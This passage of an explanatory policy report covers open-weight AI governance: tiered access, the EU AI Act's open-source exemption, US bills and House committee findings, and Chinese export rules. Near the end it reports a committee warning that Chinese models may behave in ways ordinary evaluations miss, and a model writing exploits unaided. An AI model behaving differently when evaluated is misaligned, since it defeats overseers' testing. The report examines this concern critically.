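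Even so, the Chinese government cannot switch off a copy of Chinese weights that an American company runs on an American server. It can withhold the next version, though, and the company's copy will gradually fall behind.

Developers and governments argue over open weights almost entirely because of sovereignty and competition, with transparency playing only a small part. For example, a customer who wants to keep using a model during an embargo needs only a copy that runs offline, and doesn't have to be able to interpret its weights.

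### Demonstrated harm or demonstrated safety

The July signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only after demonstrating its safety. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, the first rule allows release and the second prevents it. Requiring proof of harm leaves the decision to the developer, and a government must wait for something to go wrong before it can act. If developers must prove safety instead, evaluators decide, and a developer may have to withhold a harmless model because no test can yet show that it is harmless.

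Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access between full release and none. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would develop the tests and thresholds for these tiers with specialists in biology, chemistry and other fields. Most models would probably stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was useful to science, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives scientists access to volunteers' health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated system for experimenting with a model without receiving its weights. Some future models might not be safe enough for any open tier.

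Özcan and colleagues argue that letting each company decide whether to release its weights makes the strictest company's caution pointless if another publishes a similar model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

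Licences are not a substitute for tiered access. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Letting approved researchers download weights carries a related risk, since one dishonest or careless researcher could make them permanently public. A sandbox is safer, although researchers might not be able to run every experiment in it.

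The tiered scheme would preserve much of the scrutiny that open weights allow, because researchers could still examine restricted models. Ordinary companies would lose the low price and control over their own copy. Their objections to tiers are therefore mostly about price, competition and sovereignty, even when they talk about transparency.

Leading AI companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To get more American models published, the Manhattan Institute proposes granting this exemption on the condition that the companies publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The institute admits that few models may meet all these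 conditions.

This proposal is mainly about market share. The institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It blames the gap partly on American releases being too irregular for developers to plan around. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, Chinese releases were also more likely to carry one of two highly permissive licences (81%, against 29% of American releases).

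### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act is unusual in giving open-source models a legal advantage. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. A licence that makes large companies negotiate separate terms might not qualify.

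The developer must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. EU lawmakers kept these two duties because weights reveal little about the data used to train them. But the exemption does not require the developer to publish the data itself or the training code, so a model can qualify even if outsiders know very little about how the developer made it.

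The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, a model with 100 billion weights would reach the limit after about 17 trillion tokens:

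6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

Above the limit, developers of open-weight models must assess and reduce serious risks just as developers of closed models do. In principle, this requirement prevents the situation Özcan and colleagues had warned against, in which a system examines closed models strictly but lets equally capable open ones through with little oversight.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act makes some allowance for open weights because developers can hardly monitor misuse of a downloaded model. It encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. The European Commission can fine developers that break the Act, but a fine will not remove copies of a model that people outside Europe already have.

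### What Washington has done

The US government has so far acted against particular Chinese suppliers and has not restricted open weights in general. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. The rule is close to what Amodei had asked for in July.

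The *Open-Source AI Leadership Act*, sponsored by Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of foreign ones. The Commerce Department would identify what keeps customers from adopting American models and work with companies to fix it. It would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons, and compare their price and performance with American alternatives. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) announced on September 1, in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, that the bill had passed a subcommittee and would go to the full committee.

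The public assessments would add some transparency, because few customers can afford to test a large model themselves. But the bill calls for assessments of foreign models because of their origin. As Amodei points out, an American open-weight model with the same hacking ability would be just as useful to a criminal.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would base developers' obligations on what their systems can do. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, one of the bill's backers, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined AI package. His co-author on the original draft was still reworking the bill in November. Any bill that Congress does not pass by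 early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

On November 20 the chairmen of the two House committees published the results of their investigation, with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from all federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to prohibit spending federal cybersecurity grants on them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Smalley (2026) adds in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other AI components inside a product.

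The chairmen also want a national programme to produce American open-weight models. It would provide public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. This recommendation comes closest to solving the problem the companies described, because it would give them a cheap alternative instead of only forbidding the one they use.

The committees' case on security is mixed. They report that in September an American AI developer, unnamed in their foreword, found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could write complete exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If other testers confirm this, it is a serious warning about all open-weight models of that ability, wherever they come from. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in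 ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity columnist, calls this part "a bit handwavy" and notes that the same could be true of any AI system. He thinks the bigger danger is that American developers will lose the market to models that are good enough and far cheaper.

Some companies are already responding to the political pressure. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It also has a commercial reason to do so, since SpaceX, which bought Cursor's maker in August, develops the competing Grok models. But on December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, mainly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

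### What Beijing promotes and what it may restrict

China's government has made open release part of its industrial policy. The House committees quote a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports that tie users to Chinese technology. State funds and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers charge low prices despite heavy losses.

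Chinese state media describe the same policy as generosity. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* presents China's approach as open, inclusive and good for everyone. It accuses the sponsors of the *Open-Source AI Leadership Act* of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The accusation is fair with respect to the bill. But the newspaper praises Chinese models for low prices, easy local use and shared development, and most of those models are released without their training data.

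In October 2026, Beijing also proposed to ban the export of AI technology that generates or mutates malicious software and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The Indian Express reports that the draft cites possible attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The draft was still open for public comment in late October.

The effect on open weights depends on how the final rules define such a tool. A narrow definition would cover only programs designed for hacking, but a broad one could include a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved four in five of Moonshot's own exploit tasks. An exporter of ordinary software can ask who the buyer is and refuse a sale, whereas a developer that posts weights publicly exports them to every country at once. Under a broad definition, Chinese developers would therefore have to weaken their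 models further or keep them closed.
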